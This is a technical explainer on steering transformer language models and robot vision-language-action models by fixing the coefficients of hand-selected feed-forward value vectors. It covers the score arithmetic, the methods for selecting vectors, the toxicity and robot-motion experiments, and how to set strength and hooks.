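# Steering model behaviour by upweighting hand-selected value vectors: methods, baselines and how far the effects generalise

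## What a value vector is and what upweighting it does

Upweighting value vectors changes how a neural network behaves while it runs, without retraining it or rewording its input. It applies to transformers, the family of networks behind current language models and some robot controllers. In each layer of a transformer, one component computes a weighted sum of thousands of fixed vectors, called value vectors, many of which raise the probability of a recognisable group of words. Someone who wants more cautious text can find vectors that favour words like "safe" and "careful", hold their weights in the sum at a high number, and let the model otherwise run as usual. This is a form of steering, which means altering a model's internal activations at run time without changing its trained parameters.

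The name "value vector" comes from an analogy between part of the transformer and a key-value store, where a key determines when an entry applies and the value is what the store returns. "Value" here does not mean a moral or personal value, although *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses "value vectors" for directions that represent human values such as benevolence and power. These vectors are also different from the value vectors of attention, the transformer component that moves information from one position in a text to another.

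*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces that analogy to the transformer's creators, in 2017. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined what the keys and values of a trained model contain. In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues used the analysis to control a model, cutting toxic output from the language model GPT-2 by nearly half with ten hand-picked vectors. Häon, Stocking and colleagues applied the method to robots in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

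### The feed-forward layer as a weighted sum

A language model works on tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. For each token in the input, the model keeps a running vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by its output embedding matrix, which has one row $e_w$ for each token $w$, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives the probability of each possible next token.

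The part of each layer that matters here is the feed-forward layer, which processes one position at a time. It takes in the residual stream vector $x$ and produces an output $o$ of the same length, which the model adds to $x$. In the original design, and leaving out bias terms, the layer has two weight matrices. Each key $k_i$ comes from the first matrix and each value vector $v_i$ from the second, and the output is

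$$o = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x).$$

Here $f$ is a simple non-linear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $m_i$ is the coefficient of value vector $i$. It depends on the input and changes from token to token, while the value vector stays fixed once training ends. The 12-layer version of GPT-2 has 3,072 value vectors in each layer, or nearly 37,000 in total.

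Researchers often describe the same structure in terms of neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) defines a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, one key and one value. The key determines when and how strongly the neuron activates, and the value vector determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The neuron's activation is therefore the same number as the value vector's coefficient, so "steering a neuron" and "upweighting a value vector" describe the same operation.

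Geva and colleagues tested keys and values separately in their 2020 paper, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys and collected the 25 text beginnings that gave each key its largest coefficients. Annotators found at least one shared pattern for every key, usually a repeated last word in the lower layers and more often a common topic in the upper ones. One value vector in layer 15 ranks "part" above every other token. Of the 50 text beginnings that most strongly activated the matching key, 92% continued with "part", as in "owing in large part".

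Upweighting breaks this link between key and value. Fixing that vector's coefficient at a high number would push the model towards "part" at every position, whether or not the preceding words matched the key.

### Gated layers and negative coefficients

Many newer models compute the coefficient in a different way. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single key with two input vectors, a gate $g_i$ and a linear input $u_i$, and multiplied the two results:

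$$m_i = \phi(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x).$$

A feed-forward layer of this kind is called a gated layer. The design is called SwiGLU when $\phi$ is the Swish function, $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$, and GEGLU when $\phi$ is the similar GELU function. Both did better than ungated layers in Shazeer's tests, though he had no explanation for this. SwiGLU has since spread to the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). The output of a gated layer is still a weighted sum of value vectors, so the decomposition above holds.

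A ReLU layer can only add its value vectors, because its coefficients never fall below zero. (GPT-2 uses ungated GELU, which can fall slightly below zero.) In a gated layer, strong activations can be positive or negative, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Suppose the gate product is 2 and the linear product is −3. Swish turns the 2 into about 1.76, and multiplying by −3 gives a coefficient of about −5.3. The model then subtracts the value vector, scaled by 5.3, and tokens that the vector would normally promote become less likely. So one neuron can make "slow" more likely in one context and less likely in another, and fixing its coefficient at 3 overrides both effects.

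Gerstner and Schütze also observe that reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ does not change a gated neuron's behaviour, so the orientation of a value vector in these models is partly an accident of training. A vector for the concept "slow" may have its "slow" words at the bottom of its ranking instead of the top, and a positive coefficient would then suppress the concept.

Because the coefficient is a product, an intervention can overwrite either the whole product or just one factor. Häon and colleagues mainly overwrote the product. They also tried overwriting only the gate, which lets the linear part still vary with the input and even flip the coefficient's sign, and this performed similarly in exploratory tests. They describe the layers of both their robot models as GEGLU, but one of them, OpenVLA, is built on Llama-2-7B, which Gerstner and Schütze list as a SwiGLU model. Overwriting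 the product has the same effect under either design.

### Reading a value vector as a list of words

A value vector has the same length as the residual stream, so the output embedding matrix can multiply it too. This gives the vector's vocabulary projection, a score $e_w \cdot v_i$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. Adding the vector makes tokens with positive scores more likely, and tokens with negative scores less likely, relative to a token that scores zero. The highest-scoring tokens are the vector's top tokens. For one GPT-2 vector, these include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", which suggest a food and drink theme.

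The projection uses a matrix that the model applies only after its final layer. Using it on a vector from layer 3 assumes that layer 3 represents tokens the same way the end of the network does, an assumption that Geva and colleagues called naive in 2020. They measured how often a value vector's top token matched the word that came next in the text that most activated its key. In layers 1 to 10 of their model, the match rate was close to zero. From layer 11 it rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

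Requiring an exact match from a vocabulary of roughly 270,000 words is a strict test, though, and a vector can favour food words without its top-ranked word being the next word in any particular sentence. In 2022, Geva and colleagues used a looser test, checking whether the top tokens share a theme, and found themes at every depth. The projection is a better guide to a value vector's general subject than to the exact word it will produce, and it calls for more caution in lower layers.

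### What fixing a coefficient does to a token's score

The vocabulary projection makes it possible to estimate the effect of upweighting before running anything. Suppose the model would have given value vector $i$ the coefficient $m_i$, and someone fixes it at a strength $\alpha$ instead. Every other term in the sum stays the same, so the layer's new output is

$$o' = o + (\alpha - m_i)\,v_i.$$

The model adds this to the residual stream. If the output embedding matrix were applied at that point, the score of token $w$ would be

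$$e_w \cdot (x + o') = e_w \cdot (x + o) + (\alpha - m_i)(e_w \cdot v_i).$$

The first term on the right is the score without steering. The shift in the score is therefore

$$\Delta s_w = (\alpha - m_i)(e_w \cdot v_i).$$

Geva and colleagues call $e_w \cdot v_i$ the static score, because it never changes, and $m_i$ the dynamic coefficient. The effect of upweighting depends on the original value of $m_i$. Upweighting does nothing if $m_i$ already equals $\alpha$, and it weakens the vector if $m_i$ is higher than $\alpha$.

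Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The odds of one token against another are the exponential of the difference between their scores, because the total it divides by cancels out. Upweighting therefore multiplies the odds of $w$ by $\exp(\Delta s_w)$ relative to a token whose static score is zero.

If a value vector has a coefficient of 0.1 and a token has a static score of 0.5, fixing the coefficient at 3 raises the token's score by 2.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. If all other tokens have a static score of zero, this multiplies the token's odds by about 4.3, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming next rises only to about 4 in 1,000.

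Upweighting several vectors together has a much larger effect. Suppose ten vectors each go from 0.1 to 3, and each gives the token a static score of only 0.2. Each vector adds 0.58 to the token's score, which alone would multiply the odds by 1.8. Together they add 5.8, which multiplies the odds by about 330 and raises a 1 in 1,000 chance to about 1 in 4. A token that appears in the projection of just one of the ten vectors gets only the factor of 1.8. People who use the method therefore choose groups of vectors with a common theme, so that the tokens the vectors share gain far more than the stray tokens each one also promotes.

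### What the calculation leaves out

These figures describe the scores immediately after the steered layer, before the model chooses its next token. They omit later steps such as layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before other components use it and, in models like GPT-2, again before the output embedding matrix. If the final rescaling divides the vector by ten, the shift of 1.45 shrinks to 0.145, and the odds rise by 16% instead of more than fourfold.

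Geva and colleagues tested whether normalisation also changes which words a vector promotes. They computed the top 30 tokens of every GPT-2 value vector with and without normalisation, and the two lists overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with roughly zero for random vectors. This is decent support for inferring a vector's themes from its projection, but it does not help predict how large the effect will be.

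Normalisation also limits the effect of raising the strength $\alpha$, even though the shift in the formula grows in proportion to $\alpha$ without limit. In a real model, a very large addition dominates the residual stream, and the rescaling then shrinks everything else. Beyond some point, raising the strength barely increases the push towards the chosen words and mostly erases what the model had computed about the text.

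Upweighting a value vector also affects later layers. Their keys and gates respond to the altered residual stream, so their own coefficients change, and attention can carry the alteration to other positions. The effect may grow or fade as it passes through these layers. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models and found many that add more of the direction that activates them, mostly in the early and middle layers. Neurons towards the end of the network tended more towards removing that direction. A change made in the middle of the network could therefore be amplified first and dampened later. This inference rests on the weights alone, as they did not steer the models to test it.

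An upweighted vector is also only one of many that contribute to a layer's output. In the 2020 experiments, a typical input gave non-zero coefficients to between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 value vectors in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's combined output differed from the top token of every value vector in it. The score formula comes close to describing a vector's full effect only in the last layer, and even there the final normalisation also affects the result.

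A fixed coefficient also acts in contexts where the concept is irrelevant, which tends to make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A common measure of this is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of some real text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For scale, Shazeer's switch from ReLU to SwiGLU lowered log-perplexity on a fill-in-the-gap task from 1.677 to 1.636, which is a fall in perplexity from about 5.35 to 5.13 if the logarithms are natural.

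### How it differs from other kinds of steering

Upweighting uses vectors already in the model's weights. A more common approach computes a new direction from examples. For example, Han and colleagues collected model responses, had another model sort them by whether they expressed a given human value, and averaged the residual stream over each group. The difference between the two averages is a contrastive steering vector. They steered the model by adding $\alpha$ times this vector to the residual stream at every token position.

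A contrastive vector can point in any direction, including one that no single neuron writes. It is derived from the model's behaviour instead of a list of words, but someone has to produce and label the examples. In this method, $\alpha$ scales a vector that is added to whatever the model computed, whereas in upweighting $\alpha$ replaces a coefficient.

Han and colleagues also amplified individual neurons by multiplying their activations by a factor instead of setting them to a fixed value. This changes nearly inactive neurons less. With their factor of 7, the coefficient of 0.1 from the earlier example becomes 0.7, and the token's odds rise by a factor of about 1.35 instead of 4.3. A neuron at zero stays at zero, and a negative coefficient becomes more negative.

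Sparse autoencoders are the other main alternative. They address a known weakness of single neurons, which is that networks appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network trained on the activations of a model whose weights stay frozen. As Zhang and colleagues set it out, it turns a residual stream vector $x$ into a much longer list of activations $a$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

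$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the activations, $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$, and the penalty keeps most activations at zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a sparse-autoencoder feature, a fixed direction that ideally stands for one concept. There are typically 16 to 128 times as many features as the residual stream vector has dimensions.

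Amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature is algebraically very similar to upweighting a value vector, since both raise the weight on a fixed direction. But the autoencoder has to be trained first, usually once per layer, and its reconstruction is never perfect. Häon and colleagues accepted that value vectors are worse at separating concepts spread over several neurons, but used them because they require no additional data, and data is scarce in robotics. How much they gave up is debatable, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the difference in interpretability is small.

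### When the output is a movement

The robots in these experiments run on vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots. According to *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025), some VLAs, including OpenVLA and π0-FAST, produce movements as tokens, the way a language model produces words. Others have a separate component that outputs continuous values.

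In a VLA that uses action tokens, the vocabulary projection covers both words and movements. Häon and colleagues selected vectors by their words, such as "slow", and fixed their coefficients as described above. But the finished model never outputs the word "slow", so raising that word's score cannot by itself slow the arm. Any effect must come through the scores the same vectors give to action tokens, or through what later layers do with the altered residual stream. The score formula can estimate the direct effect on action tokens but has no term for the later layers, so only an experiment can show whether a "slow" vector produces slower movement.

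## Choosing vectors by the tokens they promote

The 24-layer version of GPT-2 has 98,304 value vectors and OpenVLA has about 352,000, too many to inspect individually. The published methods compute every vector's top tokens and search those lists for words that express the chosen concept, such as "slow". They differ in how many tokens they examine, how many matches they require, and whether a person checks the result.

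### Searching for words

In their 2022 experiments, Geva and colleagues wanted vectors that would make GPT-2's output less toxic. Their manual recipe had three steps:

1. Project every value vector onto the vocabulary and keep its top 30 tokens.
2. Search the lists for non-toxic words such as "safe" and "peace".
3. Read the matching lists and keep ten vectors whose tokens are coherent and cover different kinds of non-toxic language.

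This took less than five minutes. They accepted suitable vectors as they came across them and did not look for better ones. The ten include vectors for thanks, obligation ("should", "MUST", "ought") and openness ("transparency", "disclosure"). All ten are between layers 14 and 23, so they must come from the 24-layer GPT-2, not the 12-layer version described earlier.

They also tried selecting vectors automatically with Perspective API, a service that rates the toxicity of text. They joined each vector's top 30 tokens into one string, scored it, and drew ten vectors at random from those that scored below 0.1. (They counted text as toxic above 0.5.) A low score shows only that a list has no offensive words, so a vector for drinks or units of measurement could pass as easily as one for safety. The hand-picked set later reduced toxicity by 47%, and the automatically selected set reduced it by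 10%.

Häon and colleagues chose vectors by counting keyword matches instead of having a person read the tokens. For their physical robot, which ran π0-FAST, they searched each vector's top ten tokens and took the six vectors with the most matches. They used the keyword "low" to make the arm carry an object lower and "high" to make it carry the object higher. To make the arm move more slowly they used "slow" and "safe", and to make it move faster they used "fast" and "risk".

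A looser rule comes from Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*. They worked with DualVLN, a model that follows written directions through buildings. If $E$ is the output embedding matrix and $T(c)$ is a set of words for concept $c$, they select the neurons

$$S(c) = \{\, i : \text{Top}_{20}(E v_i) \cap T(c) \neq \emptyset \,\}.$$

A single match among a vector's top 20 tokens is enough to select it. The method also uses vectors for the opposite concept, fixed at a negative number so that the model subtracts them. In a test of just five episodes, with "forward" vectors fixed at 10 and "turn" vectors at −10, forward movements rose by 3.2% and left turns fell by 19.3%, but right turns fell by only 0.8%.

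### Grouping vectors by similarity

Häon and colleagues also used a recipe that needs only the name of the concept. They applied it to OpenVLA, to find vectors for "up":

1. Take each value vector's top five tokens and average their embeddings, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores.
2. Group each vector with its nearest neighbours, meaning the 10, 20 or 40 vectors whose averages point in the most similar direction. Average each group to find its centre.
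3. Embed the word "up" and pick the group whose centre is most similar to it.

If $T_5(i)$ is the set of top five tokens for vector $i$, the average in step 1 is

$$s_i = \sum_{w \in T_5(i)} p_w e_w, \qquad p_w = \frac{\exp(e_w \cdot v_i)}{\sum_{u \in T_5(i)} \exp(e_u \cdot v_i)}.$$

The result describes each vector only by its top five tokens. Of the ten vectors in the "up" group, five have only spellings of "up" in their top five, another includes "left", and another includes "Down". Opposites like "up" and "down" occur in similar sentences, so models tend to give them similar embeddings, and a method based on similarity has trouble separating them.

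### What the chosen vectors look like

The published lists range from very coherent to rather messy. These are some of the vectors that the researchers actually used:

| Intended concept | Model | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | GPT-2 | peaceful, stable, healthy, calm, trustworthy, impartial, stability, credibility, respected, peace |
| Non-toxic | GPT-2 | free, fit, legal, und, Free, leg, pless, sound, qualified, Free |
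| Low | π0-FAST | low, high, low, high, High, LOW, Low, Low, LOW |
| Low | π0-FAST | low, medium, LOW, high, low, MEDIUM, Low, Low, Medium, medium |
| Low | π0-FAST | low, lows, low, Darío, cushi, Valentín, ecru, LOW, LOW, chaub |
| High | π0-FAST | high, High, High, HIGH, HIGH, low, low, LOW |
| Slow | π0-FAST | çük, SLOW, slow, Slow, slow, maksi, lacable, jät, tempo |
| Fast | π0-FAST | risk, risk, Risk, risks, Risks, riesgo, RISK, RISK, risky |

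Words that seem to repeat in a vector's list of top tokens are different tokens. A vocabulary usually has separate entries for a word with and without a space before it, and for each way of capitalising it. A keyword count therefore favours vectors that promote several forms of one word. Forms of "low" can fill most of a vector's top ten even if the vector doesn't promote "down", "beneath" or "floor" at all.

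The count also doesn't penalise a vector for promoting the opposite word. Suppose a vector gives "low" a static score of 0.5 and "high" a static score of 0.4, and upweighting raises its coefficient by 10. Under the score formula from the previous section, the odds of "low" relative to a token with a static score of zero rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. But the odds of "high" rise by a factor of about 55, so "low" gains on "high" by a factor of only 2.7. Upweighting this vector mostly promotes words about levels and does little to favour one level over another. The list that includes "medium" looks more like a rating scale than a list of words about height.

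Another problem is that each speed cluster mixes two concepts. Four of the six vectors in the "fast" cluster promote "fast" and the other two promote "risk". The "slow" cluster has three vectors for "slow" and three for "safe". Any change in speed could come from either set of vectors in a cluster, and risky movement is not necessarily fast. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that they grouped vectors by similar words instead of similar behaviour, and that a cluster could mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

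### How readable value vectors are

A search for "safe" among 98,304 vectors will find some whose top tokens match, even if most vectors have no clear meaning. To test how readable typical vectors are, Geva and colleagues randomly sampled ten from every layer of two models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and the 16-layer Wikipedia model from their earlier work. Graduate students in natural language processing read each vector's top 30 tokens and looked for patterns shared by at least four of them. They described each pattern and classified it as semantic (such as mammals), syntactic (such as past-tense verbs) or, in the Wikipedia model, names. In one example, most of the 30 tokens related to positions and directions, such as "front", "rear", "upstream" and "northbound".

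In GPT-2, the students matched 37% of top tokens to a concept, an average of about 11 of the 30 tokens listed for each vector. They also matched 16% of tokens for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, so people evidently find some patterns even in random vectors. The relative gap is wider for semantic patterns, the kind someone choosing vectors usually needs. These covered 24.9% of tokens for real vectors and 4% for random ones. In the Wikipedia model, the students matched 55.1% of tokens for real vectors and 22.7% for random ones, and every pattern they found in the random vectors was a group of names.

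Each annotation took 8.5 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need nearly 14,000 hours to annotate the 24-layer GPT-2, which is why people search for keywords instead. The five-minute search for ten vectors was much less thorough than the annotation study, since the searcher only had to confirm that a list looked suitable.

Geva and colleagues think their figures underestimate how many vectors have a meaning, because the students saw words without any context and some patterns take unusual knowledge to spot, such as European villages near rivers. Patterns are also harder to spot when the model splits words into several tokens. In PaliGemma, the model from which π0 was developed, Häon and colleagues found a vector in layer 3 with the top tokens "strick", "campa", "laun", "increa", "accla" and "reluct". These look like the beginnings of "stricken", "campaign", "launch", "increase",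 "acclaim" and "reluctant", but Häon and colleagues recorded no pattern for this vector. A keyword search would also miss any concept whose words the model splits, because the whole words never appear as tokens.

### When the model subtracts the vector

A vector promotes its top tokens only when its coefficient is positive. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) had four models continue prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and averaged each neuron's coefficient over the generated tokens. The average was negative for 87% of neurons in the 24-layer GPT-2, and for about half in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, which all have gated layers.

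In GPT-2, negative coefficients never go below about −0.17, so fixing one at 3 is much like switching on a vector the model was barely using. Negative coefficients can be larger in magnitude in the gated models, so the same change can reverse a substantial contribution.

Negative coefficients also mean that a search of top tokens overlooks useful vectors. When Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of a vector from layer 15 of GPT-2, its top tokens were "harmful", "worse", "unfavorable" and "disturbing". Without the reversal, these words are at the bottom of the vector's ranking, so a positive coefficient makes them less likely. Someone trying to reduce harmful language might well want this vector, but a search for "safe" among its top tokens could easily miss it.

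To see how much such a search leaves out, Yang and colleagues studied models before and after Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They sorted the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell during this training by whether the value vector pointed toward or away from toxicity, and by the sign of its original coefficient. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the four combinations made up roughly a quarter of these neurons. In GPT-2, 51% had vectors pointing away from toxicity and negative coefficients. Only 7% had toxic vectors and positive coefficients, the combination people tend to picture when they look for "toxic neurons".

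They then picked out the vectors with at least one toxic word among their top ten tokens. There were 59 in GPT-2 and between 3 and 14 in each of the other models. Setting these vectors' coefficients to their average values after DPO produced about 20% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, and at most 2% in the others. This suggests that vectors with recognisably toxic words are a small part of what controls toxicity. Upweighting a few of them could still have a large effect, because steering usually changes coefficients far more than DPO does.

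One way to deal with the sign problem is to compare words for the concept with words for its opposite. Yang and colleagues did this by averaging the embeddings of five toxic words, and subtracting the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". If $\bar e_A$ and $\bar e_B$ are the two averages, then

$$(\bar e_A - \bar e_B) \cdot v_i = \bar e_A \cdot v_i - \bar e_B \cdot v_i,$$

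which is the vector's average static score for the first group of words minus its average for the second. The result is positive for vectors that favour the first group and negative for vectors that favour the second. For a vector that promotes both equally, like some of those in the "low" cluster, it is close to zero.

Yang and colleagues used this comparison to slightly adjust a large share of neurons instead of fixing a few at a high activation. When they adjusted 80% of neurons, all four models became less toxic than their DPO-trained versions, but the log-perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.94 to 5.82. The comparison could also help someone choose a small set of vectors by hand, by ruling out those that promote both a concept and its opposite.

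### Vectors with more than one role

A vector gives a score to every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, and thirty tokens are only 0.06% of that vocabulary. A coherent list of thirty therefore does not show that the vector has only one use. Yang and colleagues tried splitting toxicity in GPT-2 into three directions, which roughly corresponded to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another. Upweighting a vector to reduce swearing could therefore increase sexual language.

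A vector's role can also depend on the contexts where it normally activates. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives an example of a direction that promotes words about war but activates mainly on text about business and finance, where it helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the top tokens would probably take it for a military concept. Fixing its coefficient at a high value would promote words about war in every context, which differs from its usual role.

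### Recognising a word and producing it

In some cases, a vector promotes a word because the model has just read that word. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* using sparse-autoencoder features, which are fixed directions much like value vectors. They distinguish two kinds of feature, both of which can have clear top tokens: input features, which mainly respond to particular words in the text, and output features, which mainly affect what the model writes next.

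They describe each feature with two scores. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear among its top 20 tokens. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They then find the best-ranked of its top 20 tokens in the model's actual predictions, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

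where $r$ is that token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the feature amplified minus $P$ without it. When the token is near the top of the ranking, the part in brackets is close to 1, so the score is roughly the increase in the token's probability.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has five forms of "primary" as its top tokens. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Amplifying it at medium strength produced an ordinary sentence about a teacher, and at high strength the model kept repeating "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has "hair" as its top token and an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. The top tokens alone would not have predicted this difference.

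Arad and colleagues scored 100 random sparse autoencoder features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. The last third showed the reverse, and the layers in between had low scores on both. Although these features are not value vectors, the pattern is a reason to be careful with value vectors from early layers, even when their top tokens are clear.

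The "low" cluster for π0-FAST probably includes one. Its cleanest list, which contains only forms of "low" and "lower", belongs to vector 5,674. If the numbering runs from the first layer to the last, this vector is in the first of the model's 18 layers and the other five are in roughly the last quarter. Upweighting it might have an effect similar to adding "low" to the input. That could still be useful for a robot, which outputs movements rather than words.

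### Choosing by measured effect

All of these problems come from predicting a vector's effect instead of measuring it. An alternative is to upweight each candidate briefly and see what changes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this to describe what neurons and sparse-autoencoder features do. They ran 32 random passages through a model, amplified one neuron or feature, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most on average. A language model then wrote a short description based on the 20 most promoted and 20 most suppressed tokens.

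They compared this with two methods that take less compute or are more familiar. One used the vocabulary projection, taking 50 tokens from each end of the ranking. The other, the standard approach, used examples of text that strongly activate the neuron or feature. To test a description, they had the model write text while amplifying the described neuron or feature, and again while amplifying each of two random ones. A second language model read the description and tried to pick the matching text from the three, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

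Both output-based methods beat the standard approach on this test, sometimes by 15% to 30%. This was true of sparse-autoencoder features and of 2,560 ordinary neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Combining all three methods worked best. The result gives some support to selecting vectors by their top tokens, because the vocabulary projection is a better guide to what a neuron will do than the text that activates it. But the test only measures whether a description fits better than chance, so a vector could pass it and still steer weakly or produce poor text.

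Arad and colleagues tested more directly whether measuring the effect leads to better steering, by counting how many of a feature's top tokens appeared in each steered text. Without filtering, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Choosing features from later layers without using the score gave about 0.8, so depth explains only part of the improvement. The test is somewhat circular because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same top tokens.

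A separate benchmark, AxBench, avoids this problem by testing how well a method steers towards given concepts. For an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. These are gains of 86% and 21% over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered features. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the lower results that AxBench originally reported for sparse autoencoders.

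These averages also include only the features that passed the filter. In the earlier test, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features, so some concepts may have no good feature to choose. The output score takes only one run of the model per feature, so it is practical for checking a shortlist of value vectors found by keyword. For a robot, the check would have to look at action tokens or movement instead of words.

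Gradients offer a way to estimate the effect of every vector at once. Let $F$ be any number that measures the behaviour, such as the score of an action token for a small movement, and let $g$ be the gradient of $F$ with respect to the residual stream just after the feed-forward layer. Changing the coefficient of value vector $i$ from $m_i$ to $\alpha$ changes $F$ by approximately

$$\Delta F \approx (\alpha - m_i)(g \cdot v_i).$$

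This has the same form as the score formula in the previous section, with $g$ in place of the token embedding $e_w$, but $g$ accounts for all the later layers. A single backward pass gives $g$ for every layer, but $g$ depends on the input, so it must be averaged over many examples. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and moving a coefficient from near zero to 10 is a large change. Gradients are therefore better for shortlisting vectors than for making the final choice.

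Even with a good ranking, the number of vectors to use still has to be chosen. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares several methods of ranking sparse-autoencoder features by steering with different numbers of top-ranked features. With every method, performance levelled off or fell beyond some number, as features with little effect or the wrong effect began to outweigh the useful ones. The same could happen with value vectors, since a seventh or eighth "low" vector might promote "high" almost as much as "low".

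## Setting the strength, the layers and the timing

After choosing a set of value vectors, the experimenter has to decide how far to raise their coefficients, in which layers, and at which tokens. Papers often describe the strength with a phrase like "upweight by 10", which can mean any of three operations with very different effects.

### Three ways to raise a coefficient

The options are to fix the coefficient at a number, to multiply it, or to add to it. With the number 10, they give these results:

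| Operation | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0 | Starting from −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix at 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Multiply by 10 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Add 10 | 10.2 | 10 | 9.9 |

Multiplying the coefficient, as Han and colleagues did, is therefore a poor way to activate a vector whose coefficient is near zero, and it steers the model in the wrong direction if the coefficient is negative.

Fixing a coefficient and adding to it give nearly the same result when the original coefficient is small, but coefficients in gated layers can be large. For the neuron at −5.3 in the earlier example, adding 10 gives 4.7, while fixing sets the coefficient to 10. Adding also preserves the differences between tokens that fixing removes, so the vector still contributes more where the text activates it more strongly.

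Under the score formula, the effect depends heavily on whether the vector's coefficient is fixed at a value, multiplied or added to. Suppose a token has a static score of 0.5 and the coefficient starts at 0.2. Fixing the coefficient at 10 raises the token's score by 4.9 and its odds by a factor of about 134. Multiplying it by 10 raises the score by 0.9 and the odds by a factor of about 2.5, while adding 10 raises the score by 5 and the odds by a factor of about 148.

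Checking a paper's formula as well as its wording is therefore important. Häon and colleagues write that they upweight six vectors "by a coefficient of 10", which sounds like multiplication, but their formula replaces each coefficient with α, which is 10 here. Someone who repeated the experiment by multiplying would hardly change a coefficient that started near zero, and might wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

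### Strengths used in published experiments

In their toxicity experiment, Geva and colleagues fixed ten coefficients at 3, which they call relatively high, citing one of their charts. But the chart plots the scores that vectors give to tokens, and each score is the coefficient multiplied by the static score, so the chart doesn't directly show whether 3 is a high coefficient.

Their other measurements help to put the coefficient of 3 in context. They looked at cases where a feed-forward layer in the 24-layer GPT-2 moved a token to the top of the ranking, where it stayed. The ten strongest vectors in that layer gave the token a score of 1.3 on average, and the highest of the ten scores averaged 8.5. With a coefficient of 3, a vector needs a static score of about 0.4 to match the first figure and 2.8 to match the second. So whether 3 is high may depend on the vector.

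Häon and colleagues used α = 10 on the physical robot, with six vectors in a 3-billion-parameter model, and did not explain the choice. In simulation, they tried strengths of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 20 on the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA, with groups of 10 and 20 vectors. These strengths are not directly comparable with the strength of 3 used in GPT-2, because value vectors and residual streams differ in length between models.

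### Where to make the change in a gated layer

Programmers usually change a coefficient while a model runs by attaching a hook, a small function that intercepts the numbers passing through one part of the network. In an ungated layer like GPT-2's, the hook goes just after the activation function, whose outputs are the coefficients.

A gated layer has three weight matrices. In PyTorch's *FeedForward*, a component for building Llama 2's feed-forward layer, they are named `gate_proj` (the gate), `up_proj` (the linear part) and `down_proj` (which holds the value vectors).

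To set the coefficients directly, the hook has to change the input to `down_proj`, which is the last point where each neuron has its own number. The 500th number in the output is for a dimension of the residual stream and doesn't correspond to neuron 500.

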